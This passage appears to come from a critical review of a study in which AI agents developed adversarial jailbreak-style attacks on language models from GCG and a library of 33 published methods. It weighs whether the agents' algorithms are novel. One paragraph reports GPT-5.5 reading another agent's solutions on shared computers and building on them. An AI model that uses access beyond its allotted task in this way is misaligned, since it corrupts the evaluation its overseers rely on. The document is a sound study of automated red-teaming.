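The control was imperfect, though, because the agents still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published attack. Both models' training data probably included much of the attack literature. Without this exposure to published attacks, the gap might have been larger. The runs with the library also began from the strongest older method, so they had a better starting point as well as the library. Even so, Opus's 2.12 beat the strongest older method's 3.78 at default settings on the same task, but not its 1.70 after tuning.

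In another leak, GPT-5.5 noticed during its run with GCG alone that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Without a log, an assessor might have mistaken any similarity between the two agents' solutions for independent discovery.

Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 arrived at the same algorithm independently, as practitioners might in the small experiment for testing obviousness. This is modest evidence that the combination was obvious to try. But both agents received a score after every attempt, so they may have used the scores to find an idea that neither would have predicted at the start.

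The researchers suspect that their set-up limited how inventive the agents could be. Each experiment was a complete run of an attack, while a human researcher would test half-formed ideas, look at why they failed and gradually learn how the model behaves. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Letting the agents run small, partial experiments with the same computing budget would test it.

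It would also help to have an outside expert retrace the lineage without knowing which ideas the researchers had labelled new, since the researchers did the original tracing themselves. The same expert should also judge a few human-written attacks from the library, several of which are modified versions of GCG. If most of those also turn out to be recombinations, then recombination is typical of the whole field, and we learn little about AI agents in particular from the verdict.

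We compared the agents' algorithms with the 33 attack methods in their library and with one earlier source from optimisation. The winning method for random strings is a recombination because its parts were known and merging such parts was already common practice. Some additions in the other runs may be new to this family of attacks, but we have not established that they are new to optimisation. The improvement over tuned older methods holds on average but not on two of the five models. We cannot tell from the study whether the agents could invent more under a different set-up.
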